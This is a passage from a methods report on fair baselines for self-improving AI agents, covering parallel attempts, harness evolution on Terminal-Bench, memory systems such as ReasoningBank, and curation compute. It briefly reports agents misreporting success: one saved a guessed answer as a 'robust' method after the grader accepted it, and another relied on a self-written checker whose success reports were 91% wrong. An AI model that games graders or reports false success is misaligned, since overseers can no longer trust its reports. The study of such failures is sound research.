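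This result depends on the tasks. A competition problem fits into one prompt and has a reliable judge, whereas in a large code repository the agent has to explore the code before it can write anything useful. The result still shows that attempt length needs tuning. In the same study, the best spending limit for a single agent attempt was finite, so beyond some point starting again worked better than continuing. A static arm that makes one very long attempt may therefore be a weak baseline even if it spends the full budget, and researchers should choose its attempt length on the development tasks.

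A poor method for choosing among attempts can also undermine the baseline. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), models translate questions into Cypher, a graph database query language. The parallel arm drew three candidate queries at a higher sampling temperature and returned the first that produced a non-empty result.

| Arm (GLEU score, higher is better) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
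|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.4180 | 0.5270 |
| Three parallel attempts, first non-empty result | 0.3728 | 0.4671 |
| Step-by-step correction checked against the database | 0.4378 | 0.5421 |

Three attempts did worse than one. The rule accepted the first candidate for 79% to 91% of queries, so the other two rarely mattered, and the arm amounted to a single attempt at a less suitable temperature. The paper limits its conclusion to sampling with a weak selector. Beating this arm would have shown very little about the value of a loop's upgrades.

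### Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a loop that upgrades a harness does better than plain attempts. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent does in a command-line terminal, such as compiling old software or recovering a damaged database. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a minimal harness with one tool for running shell commands and had five attempts per task. They ran the whole experiment twice for each method.

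The loop was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). In each round, the current harness attempts every task once, then an improver built on the same model uses a summary of the attempts to rewrite the harness. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of AHE that searches outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. That makes sense if the aim is to measure learning from feedback, but it means the results apply to a reduced version of AHE.

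They call this method harness evolution. In a variant called harness scaling, the improver rewrites the harness for one task at a time, between attempts at that task. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent. "Pass@1" is nominally the score with one attempt, and "pass@5" is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed.

| Method | No tests available | With tests: pass@1 | With tests: pass@5 |
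|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, five rounds of harness evolution did not improve the average score, and on GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. Parallel sampling, with the model choosing among its own five results, raised the score on all three models. Small differences in this table mean little, since the starting harness on GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 in the experiment without tests and 56.9 in the one with tests, although a single attempt is the same in both. The 4.1-point gain from parallel sampling is more convincing than most of the others because it is consistent across models.

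With tests, parallel sampling scores 82.0 and harness evolution 69.7, but the two scores measure different things. Parallel sampling makes five attempts, runs the benchmark's own tests on all of them and submits one that passed. Its pass@1 is therefore effectively a pass@5, which is why the two columns agree. Harness evolution uses the tests to help choose the harness, and its pass@1 then measures single attempts without selecting among them. Most of the 12-point gap comes from this difference in how the two methods use the tests.

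Comparing pass@5 with pass@5 removes it, and the gap shrinks to three points. Even this remainder comes almost entirely from the weakest model.

| At least one of five attempts passes | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Sequential refinement | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 |
| Harness evolution | 83.2 | 89.3 | 64.6 |

Parallel sampling and harness evolution perform about equally on the two stronger models. Sequential refinement beats harness evolution on all three models, by 4 to 13 points. A static agent that reads its own test results therefore does better here than a loop that uses test results to rewrite the harness. This conclusion doesn't depend on the mismatch in pass@1. The fair comparison of single attempts is 67.6 for the starting harness against 69.7 for the upgraded one, and that two-point gain was measured on tasks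 the loop had already practised on.

The scores with tests are also higher than most users could expect, since real tasks seldom come with the tests that will decide whether the work is acceptable. The column without tests is a better guide for these users. There, the model had to choose among five attempts itself, and it recovered only about 30% of the gain that the tests made possible. A larger budget doesn't seem to fix this. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, the parallel sampling score rose from 84.8 to 88.7 with tests but went from 74.7 to 73.6 without them.

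The scores with tests also show that the tasks vary widely in difficulty. If Claude Opus 4.6 had the same 70% chance of solving every task, five attempts would solve 99.8% of them, but it solved 84.8%. Its chance on some tasks must therefore be close to zero. Wang and colleagues found that the improver made sensible edits, such as adding a reminder to back up a database before opening it or allowing more time for slow installations. Most of these edits stored a fix for a particular task. They saved time on tasks the agent could already solve sometimes, but the same group of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

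### The held-out test

A loop that learns only task-specific fixes should gain nothing on new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for harness evolution, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 held-out tasks. With one attempt per held-out task, the evolved harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 63.3 to 64.5, left GPT-5.4's at 72.1, and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 54.4 to 53.0. The average stayed at 63.2. A rerun with twice the budget on Claude Opus 4.6 ended at 63.0.

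A test on 34 tasks can't rule out a small gain. If every task has a success rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, as in the mixed set above, two runs give a standard error (the typical size of the random error) for the difference between two scores of about 5 points for one model and 3 for the average of three. A true gain of 2 or 3 points could easily show up as zero, but a gain of 6 or more probably could not. The loop was also short, with five or ten rounds from a minimal harness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loop overfits its practice tasks. The lack of a measured gain and the task-specific edits support that conclusion, at least for this loop at this length.

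The paper left parallel sampling and sequential refinement out of this test because neither produces a reusable harness. Both could still have been run on the 34 tasks, with the model choosing among its own results, and this would have been the right full-budget baseline. The omission matters little here because the upgraded harness didn't beat even a single attempt.

This comparison would matter for a loop that does gain on held-out tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that tries to prevent overfitting. A critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers, later rounds are allowed fewer changes at once, and a harness that uses more tokens must score higher to be accepted. After evolving on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, the harness gained 6.0 points there and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the loop had never used. A harness evolved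 on other engineering tasks gained 4.3 points on a separate engineering benchmark.

These gains are evidence that harness upgrades can carry over to new tasks, but a few retries could produce gains of the same size. Xia and colleagues compare their loop with the starting harness and with four other loops that had the same budget of candidates. None of these arms makes repeated attempts. The upgraded harness uses 30% fewer tokens than one from the same loop without the restrictions, but the loop's rule allows token use to rise as long as the score also rises. The comparison lacks an arm that gives the starting harness as many tokens per task as the upgraded one and uses them for retries.

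### Where changing the harness won

Wang and colleagues found the opposite in games. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting, and allowed 2,000 actions in each. The games have 7.3 levels on average. The static arm ran VISTA, a carefully built harness for such games, with its memory functions switched off, though the agent still refined its play as the game went on. In the second arm, the agent could also write and revise notes, as in the original VISTA. In the third, it could write skills and tools as well.

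| What may change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8: score | Levels solved | GPT-5.6 Terra: score | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 | 3.5 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 5.4 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| Memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 6.2 | 38.2 | 4.8 |

The scores rise by 79% and 81% from the first row to the last. These gains are unlikely to be luck, because the agent that could change everything beat the static one on 19 of the 25 games with Claude Opus 4.8 and on 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

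In one game, for example, the player has to match small symbols, which GPT-5.6 Terra misread. With memory alone, it filled its notes with combinations that hadn't worked and had solved one of six levels after 1,415 actions. With tools, it wrote a short program that read the symbols pixel by pixel and compared them in every rotation and reflection, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. More attempts with the old harness would probably have repeated the misreading.

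The 80% figure is the gain in score, which depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as how many levels it solves. The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's actions and the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. A tool that saves actions can therefore raise the score steeply even if the agent solves no more levels. The number of levels solved rose by 38% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 37% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The static arm also lacked a memory, which might instead explain the gain, as the next section discusses. Compared with the arm that could change its memory, the gain in score is 31% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 47% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

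The budgets were matched in game actions, so thinking didn't count toward them. Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 130 times per game and GPT-5.6 Terra almost 200 times, and some of these tools searched through possible moves without making any. For Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues didn't count harness editing toward the budget, and argued that counting it would strengthen their conclusion because harness evolution had already lost. That argument doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness won. Someone who pays for tokens would need to know how well the static agent does with the same number of tokens.

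The second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, has a stricter budget of 12 hours of elapsed time, including time spent editing the harness. In each of five tasks, the agent writes a program to play a complex game, such as NetHack or a theme park simulation, then submits it for a score and improves it. The static arm used Claude Code or Codex, the coding harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. In the other arm, an improver could revise the harness after every three submissions or every two hours. The improver raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average gain of about 11%.

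This evidence is weaker because it comes from only five tasks, with two runs of each. Changing the harness beat the static agent on four tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and on three with GPT-5.4. The gap also depended on the budget. With GPT-5.4 on a game about running a transport company, the static agent led by 49.5 to 20.6 after two hours, but by only 51.6 to 50.5 after twelve.

Neither set of games has a parallel arm. On the theme-park task, the static agent with Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.4 within two hours and made no progress in the remaining ten, while the other arm went on to 47.8. An agent stuck like this might do better if it started over, and three fresh four-hour runs would have tested that within the same twelve-hour budget.

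Wang and colleagues offer several reasons for the contrast with Terminal-Bench. Agents already do well there, and the remaining failures may be due to the model. Most of the solvable tasks need only a shell and a basic prompt, so a better harness adds little. The games leave more room for improvement, are unlike anything the models have practised, and give constant, detailed feedback. They add that the models may have trained for Terminal-Bench, or may not yet be good enough at rewriting a harness.

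The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle which of these reasons is right. The game experiment used newer models in most cases, better starting harnesses and different baselines. More importantly, harness evolution on Terminal-Bench had to produce one harness for many tasks, while in the games the agent adapted its harness to one game at a time. The fairest comparison is with harness scaling, which also adapts to a single task. It roughly tied with the static arms on Terminal-Bench, scoring 71.8 against 72.3 without tests and 85.6 against 87.1 with them. A similar method won clearly in the games, so the nature of the tasks probably matters.

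The ARC-AGI-3 result is also limited to adaptation within a game, where the tools carry over from one level to the next. The experiment didn't test whether they help in a different game. The room for improvement depends on the model, since VISTA with memory switched on has reached a perfect score on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.

### Sampling the changes themselves

A static agent can also spend the loop's budget on proposing many complete candidates from scratch, scoring them all and keeping the best, instead of making more attempts at the tasks. This baseline has the same selection step as a self-improvement loop, but no candidate builds on an earlier one.

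*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling with systems that evolve programs over many generations. It also tested a second baseline, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of quality. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second baseline did so on six. There was only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so these exact counts could easily change. On ten optimisation problems with 50 programs each, both baselines won eight.

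Across ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two. The second baseline did so in six. Seeing earlier work evidently helped, although choosing the best of it may not have been necessary.

Of Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, the one on harnesses is the closest to self-improvement. ShinkaEvolve and another system, ADAS, searched for sequences of model calls that would solve competition mathematics problems, while independent sampling had 50 scored candidates for the same task. When the winning harnesses were scored ten times each, ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating independent sampling in a given run. On the test problems, all of these harnesses lost to a hand-written one that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

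Differences between the agents' prompts can distort these comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints about where large circles tend to go. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. If a self-improving loop starts with such hints and the baseline doesn't, the loop can appear to have discovered ideas that were already in its prompt.

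### The original training algorithm with the same twelve hours

The same principle applies when the upgrade is a new way of training a model. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The modified code then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours, and an evaluator that the agent never had access to scores the resulting model. The original code gets the same hardware, time limit and evaluator. The agents improve other models rather than themselves, but a self-improving agent that changed its own weights would need the same baseline.

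The benchmark scores results from ten repositories on a common scale, where 0 is a model with no useful information, 0.1 is the original algorithm's result and 1 is a perfect result. The mean over 290 trials with current models was 0.166. In 124 of those trials (43%), the agent's version scored below 0.1, which is worse than leaving the code unchanged.

Two repositories account for most of the lead. One trains a model to solve Sokoban puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the other removes weights from a large model in a single pass. Several agents reached a perfect or nearly perfect score on Sokoban, and those with perfect scores had the model imitate correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. The mean over the remaining eight repositories is only about 0.12, counting trials that produced no model as zero.

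Agents and baselines with the same compute allowance don't always use the same amount of it. In the repository that removes weights, the original procedure runs once, does no training and stops. One agent added a long stage of further training, and the smaller model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell from 53.4 to just over 13. Some of this improvement comes from using hours that the original procedure left idle. Extra running time may also explain part of the gains in many of the other submissions, because 96% of those that changed anything altered how long the training ran or how often it saved its progress. A stricter baseline would run the original algorithm with its length tuned to fill the twelve hours.

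The comparison also leaves out the four hours of exploration. Chi and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether the new code is better under identical conditions, and it does that well. Testing whether the agent's time was well spent would require giving the baseline four hours too, for example for an automatic search over learning rates and batch sizes. That baseline could be hard to beat. Of the 263 submissions that made a change the researchers could classify, 141 altered only settings of this kind, such as training length, learning rate or the number of trainable weights. Chi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent's edits to a training script behaved much like an automatic search over settings and did worse than two standard search methods.

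## Comparing with an agent that only stores and retrieves experience

A self-improving agent works through many other tasks before it reaches the held-out ones, and its lead over the static agent may come mostly from what it recorded along the way. How well a memory baseline tests this depends on what the memory stores and what the agent retrieves from it.

### What goes into a memory and what comes out

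ReasoningBank handles each new task in five steps, as Ouyang and colleagues describe:

1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the past tasks whose descriptions are most similar to the new one and copies the notes from them into the agent's instructions.
2. **Attempt.** The agent works on the task with these notes in its prompt.
3. **Judge.** The same model reads the attempt and labels it a success or a failure.
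4. **Write.** The model reads the attempt again and writes up to three short notes. After a success they explain what worked, and after a failure they describe how to avoid the mistake. The prompt forbids naming particular websites or queries, so that the notes apply elsewhere.
5. **Store.** The system adds the notes to its collection.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. It was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on self-contained websites, such as finding a product or posting in a forum. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed.

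*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more compact memory that stores routines, called workflows. One workflow might list the clicks that lead from a code repository's page to its list of contributors. The system can write workflows in advance from training examples, which resembles a curation baseline, or from test tasks as they arrive. Synapse, which is simpler still, keeps the raw logs of successful attempts and shows them to the agent as examples.

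| | Raw logs (Synapse) | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Successes | Successes | Successes and failures |
| Written after a task | The log of the attempt | At most one workflow, of two to five steps | Up to three notes |
| Growth of the store | With every success | Only when a workflow is new | With almost every task |

Implementations differ in how many stored workflows they put into the prompt. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on condensing agents' memories, describes Agent Workflow Memory as retrieving only the most relevant workflows. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) include every stored workflow, so their prompt grows as more workflows are stored.

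An agent with memory uses extra compute to judge each attempt and write notes about it, because each task requires sending the attempt to the model again. It also sends the retrieved notes to the model at every step, so 1,000 tokens of notes add 20,000 input tokens to a 20-step attempt, although most of these are cached. But good notes can shorten attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, ReasoningBank reduced the average attempt from 9.7 steps to 8.3.

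### Building a fair memory arm

The memory arm should use the starting agent's model and harness and draw on the same experience as the loop. This experience consists of every attempt the loop made on the development tasks, including attempts by versions it later rejected, along with the scores and error messages.

Some of the loop's logs may be of little use to the starting agent, because later versions rely on tools it doesn't have. Researchers can instead let the starting agent make its own attempts on the same development tasks, with the same amount of compute as the loop. The compute that the loop spends on proposing and testing upgrades can then go towards more attempts to learn from, or towards choosing between memory designs. If researchers have enough compute to run both baselines, one using the loop's logs and one using the starting agent's own attempts, they should compare the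 loop with the stronger one.

That choice matters because the most elaborate memory isn't always the strongest. In Ouyang and colleagues' WebArena tests, raw logs added 0.9 to 1.6 points to the success rate, while ReasoningBank added 4.6 to 8.3. But Ye and colleagues found that raw logs did better than ReasoningBank on SCUBA, a set of 267 tasks in customer-management software. Raw logs raised the success rate from 29.7% to 33.2%, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 28.0% for Agent Workflow Memory.

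Both agents should have equal room in the prompt. If the upgrades added 3,000 tokens of instructions, the memory agent may retrieve up to 3,000 tokens of notes. It can use the rest of its deployment budget for extra steps or attempts.

If researchers freeze the upgraded agent during the held-out test but let the memory agent keep learning from the result of each task, the memory agent gets feedback that the upgraded agent lacks. Both agents should either stop learning before the test or keep learning throughout it and see the tasks in the same order.

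Researchers should also search the memory for leaked test material. In *SEAR*, a study of agents that write control programs for robots, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the memories they had planned to use in a test with hidden instructions. One contained a hidden instruction word for word, and another matched 27 of the 160 instructions in one set of tasks.

### Wiped and irrelevant memories

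One control that helps explain why a memory works is to wipe it between tasks. The agent can still take notes during a task and read them when it retries, but it starts each new task with an empty memory. This separates the value of taking notes within a task from that of carrying experience over to later tasks.

The second control fills the memory with notes from unrelated tasks, with the same format and length. This isolates the effect of the added text, which might distract the agent or make it more careful. Notes from unrelated tasks can still contain useful general advice, such as checking an answer before submitting it, so a stricter version uses neutral text.

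The invented agent that rose from 50 to 60 tasks might produce these results if every arm had the same budget:

| Arm | Tasks solved out of 100 | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no memory | 50 | – | – |
| Memory wiped after each task | 53 | +3 | Note-taking within a task |
| Notes from unrelated tasks | 52 | −1 | The effect of the added text |
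| Notes from relevant tasks | 58 | +6 | Relevant past experience |
| Upgraded agent | 60 | +2 | What the upgrades add beyond memory |

The upgraded agent solves ten more tasks than the starting agent, but an unchanged agent with a memory solves eight of those ten.

### The same tokens spent on more steps

A memory arm also has to outperform a static agent that uses the same number of tokens to do more work. Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence that memory can be the better use of those tokens. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.7% with ReasoningBank and one attempt per task. Without memory, it scored 39.0% with one attempt and 42.2% when it kept the best of five. The small gain from five attempts may partly reflect a weak method of choosing among them.

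Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with newer models in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*. They ran 655 WebArena tasks three times with each of three models. The memory arms could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15 because it used no tokens on memory. One arm, Agent Skill Induction, stores its experience as short Python functions. The table gives the success rate and the thousands of tokens used per task.

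| Arm | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model and used the fewest tokens with two of them. On a set of simpler office tasks, run only with Qwen, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6% and used 9% fewer tokens.

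However, the plain agent had an advantage unrelated to memory. Hajimiri and colleagues removed duplicated text from the web pages it read, to make room for the extra steps, but not from the pages the other arms read. Shorter pages save tokens and might make the tasks easier, so the cleaner pages could explain some of the plain agent's lead over the best of the other arms, which is only 2 to 4 points. A stricter comparison would clean the pages for every arm. The results still show that a memory arm's lead over an agent limited to 10 steps can disappear when the plain agent spends a similar number of tokens.

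### Luck and task order

Ye and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three web benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require understanding images) and SCUBA. GPT-5-mini carried out the tasks and wrote the notes stored in memory. They ran each setting in full three times, starting with an empty memory each time. They gave the note-writing model the true result of each task instead of a judge's verdict. This report treats both systems as memory baselines, although Ye and colleagues call them self-improving.

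On the first two benchmarks they also shuffled the tasks in two different ways. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark and memory | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
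| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, Agent Workflow Memory | 29.7 | 28.0 | – | – |
| SCUBA, ReasoningBank | 29.7 | 31.1 | – | – |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With six runs per arm, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07. A small benefit is plausible but not established. Both gains are much smaller than the 7.2 points that Ouyang and colleagues reported with Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the same tasks. Ye and colleagues found a gain of only 2.0 points with that model, but they used a different harness and their agent started from a higher score.

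The baseline agent has no memory, and the compute budgets aren't matched. The memory agents use extra compute to write and read notes, so their gains would probably look even smaller against a baseline with the same budget. The baseline could use that extra compute for retries. It solved 65.4% of the WebArena tasks in at least one of three runs, 10.6 points more than in a single run, but getting that gain in practice would require a reliable grader.

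Shuffling the WebArena tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain into an average loss of 4.5 points. The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers, and the benchmark's creators seem to have written easier tasks first. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plot, the agent without memory solves about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. An agent with memory can therefore collect notes from successes before it reaches the hard tasks. In a shuffled order, it meets hard tasks early and may learn the wrong lessons from them.

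This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate difficulty. Shuffling also separates any similar tasks that the default order places together, so fewer useful notes may be available when the agent needs them. An order that keeps similar tasks together but starts with the hard ones would help distinguish the two effects. Shuffling doesn't always hurt, as ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena in both shuffled orders. But with two other models on WebArena, one shuffled order lowered ReasoningBank's score by 3.0 and 3.5 points from the default order, leaving both models below their scores without memory.

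Some notes were wrong. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find out whether it could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university within an hour. The map page didn't load directions, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance and guessed the driving time. The grader accepted the answer, and the agent saved the method as a "robust" fallback. In runs where this note appeared early, the agent retrieved it repeatedly on later map tasks. Other notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use, or asking the user for confirmation when there was no user to reply.

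Ye and colleagues tried to repair this by giving the note-writing model more information:

- the grader's criteria and scores for the finished task
- reports of clicks and other actions that had failed
- a clearer prompt that ruled out strategies the agent couldn't use

Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. The paper reports that this recovers 31% of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. The changes close about 44% of the gap to the agent without memory, which still scored higher. The grader's criteria can also contain the expected answer, so a memory arm that uses them receives more feedback than a loop that receives only scores.

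Memory also made the results vary more between runs. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 cases (two memory systems on twelve groups of tasks), stayed the same in two and fell in five. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An early accident such as the distance calculation can affect every later task in the run. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the pattern is weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

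### An inherited library or several fresh attempts

In SEAR, an agent has one hour (two for RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks) to write and test a Python program that makes a simulated robot do a task. The agent can then save code and notes in a library for later tasks. The system keeps these items without first testing whether they help, so the library counts as a memory, although its reusable code makes it similar to a harness upgrade.

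Wang and colleagues compare three arms with the same time for each task. One inherits the library from earlier tasks. Another starts every task with an empty library, which is the wiped-memory control. The third also has no library and splits its time into three fresh attempts, then keeps the program with the best validation score. This makes it possible to split the first arm's lead over the third into two parts:

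library − best of three = (one long session − best of three) + (library − one long session)

The first part is the value of one long session over three short ones, and the second is the value of the inherited library. These are the success rates on RoboLab's test scenes, in per cent:

| Model | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session | Two-hour session with library | Long session adds | Library adds |
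|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 | −2.8 | +2.0 |

Short attempts work when the model succeeds quickly. The median time to the first success was 21 minutes for GPT-5.6-sol and 36 for Gemini-3.6-flash, so a 40-minute attempt was often long enough. Kimi-k3's median was 88 minutes, and it submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. The agents also didn't know that the short attempts on RoboLab would end after 40 minutes. About half of the library arm's 45-point lead over best-of-three with Kimi-k3 therefore comes from cutting attempts off too early. Without the wiped-memory arm, the whole lead would have looked like learning from past tasks.

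The library helped most when the agent did moderately well without it. Across five models and five groups of tasks, it added an average of 12.0 points when the agent's score without it was between 30% and 80%, but only 0.9 points when that score was above 80% and 3.0 when it was below 30%. Strong agents had little room to improve, and weak ones rarely reused what they had saved.

Some of the apparent benefit of a library is luck. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where an agent without a library had failed a task completely in two runs. An agent with a library had some success on 32.5% of these cases, compared with 22.5% for a third run without one. About two thirds of the library's apparent successes would therefore probably have happened without it.

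The library's contents also matter. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library and 42.4% with its own, but 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's and 55.7% with Kimi-k3's. Its own library contained mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks on whether a grasp had worked. GPT-5.6-sol with its own library is therefore a weak memory baseline, and a self-improving loop that beats it might still lose to the same model with a better library.

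Mistakes can persist too. In a separate experiment where the agents practised without a grader, one agent wrote a program to check whether it had placed objects correctly. The program reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent carried these reports into later sessions as fact, and the run ended with a score of 4.6%. Two runs with the same setup but without that program scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

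The agents are given equal time on the current task, but this doesn't count the time spent building the library. By the time an agent with a library reached RoboLab, it had worked on 207 earlier tasks for up to an hour each. The 105 RoboLab tasks allow 210 hours in total, so counting the earlier work could roughly double the budget. If only RoboLab performance matters, the plain agent should get a second full session on each task. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that running three full sessions per task and choosing the best by validation score raised the success rate by about 15 points over one session. Two sessions would gain less, though possibly enough to match the 6 points the library added for Claude Opus 5. The 22 points it added for Kimi-k3 would be harder to match.

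If all 312 tasks had to be done anyway, building the library would take few extra resources, because both arms would have worked on the earlier tasks. The budgets are also matched in hours rather than compute.

### When memory explains a loop's gain

If an unchanged agent with the same experience and compute budget scores as high as the self-improving loop, memory explains the loop's gain. This explanation is stronger if the gain disappears when the memory is wiped or its notes are replaced with irrelevant ones, and if the gain occurs mainly on held-out tasks that resemble earlier ones.

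On the ARC-AGI-3 games, memory's share of the full system's gain depended on the measure. Memory alone accounted for 47% of the gain in score with Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% with GPT-5.6 Terra, but about 53% and 85% of the gain in levels solved. So with GPT-5.6 Terra, memory was enough for most of the additional levels, while the ability to write tools mainly helped the agent finish in fewer actions.

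A memory arm fails as a baseline when its notes are poor, when the agent is too weak to produce anything worth saving, or when the order of tasks leads it to learn the wrong lessons. It can then score lower than an agent with no memory. A loop that beat ReasoningBank by four points on the shuffled WebArena tasks would still do slightly worse than the static agent making one attempt per task. Researchers should run the static agent alongside the memory arm, try several task orders, and compare the loop with whichever arm does better.

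## Comparing with curated data and instructions

Curation means selecting material in advance, whereas a memory holds whatever the agent happened to experience. The material can be data for training a model's weights or text for its context, such as a guide or a "skill" (a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of job).

One-pass curation applies a fixed rule once. For example, a team might sample ten solutions to each problem from the starting model, keep those that pass the tests, and train on them. A self-improvement loop curates repeatedly, using the results of each batch to choose the next, so the comparison has to test whether this repetition was worth the compute it used.

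### What both arms need to share

The one-pass arm should have the same inputs as the loop:

- the same problems, code repositories and documents to build data from
- the same labels, meaning reference answers, tests and judges' scores
- the same teacher, if a stronger model writes solutions for the weaker one to learn from
- the same hours of human work on prompts, filtering rules and checks
- the same training settings, or the same budget for tuning them

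The one-pass arm may also use the starting model's failures on the development tasks, since these exist before any upgrade. It shouldn't use the failures of the model it trains, because responding to those is what distinguishes the loop from a single pass. One exception is a small pilot run to catch formatting mistakes, which counts toward the arm's own budget.

Curated text, like a memory, should get the same amount of space in the prompt as the loop's own instructions. The one-pass arm can write several guides, score them all on the development tasks and keep the best, as long as it doesn't use the scores to write new ones.

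### What generation and training cost

For a model with P parameters, generating one token takes about 2P arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6P operations: 2P to compute the model's prediction and 4P to work out how each parameter should change. These estimates leave out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which increase with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, P is the number in use.

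Suppose a team generates ten candidates of similar length for each one it keeps, and ends up with T tokens of training data. Generation takes 10T × 2P = 20PT FLOPs and training on the data once takes 6PT, so generation is 77% of the total. If a judge model of the same size reads every candidate, that adds roughly another 20PT, and training falls to 13% of the total.

These proportions depend on the setup. Training on the data three times raises the training compute to 18PT. Using a teacher ten times the size of the trained model raises the generation compute to 200PT. LoRA, which trains only a small adapter on top of frozen weights, uses about 4P of compute per token instead of 6P.

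### One pass with the same total

Suppose a loop runs for four rounds. In each round it generates 10T tokens, keeps T of them, and retrains the starting model once on everything it has kept so far. The table compares this loop with three one-pass arms.

| Arm | Tokens generated | Tokens kept | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, four rounds | 40T | 4T | 80PT | 60PT | 140PT |
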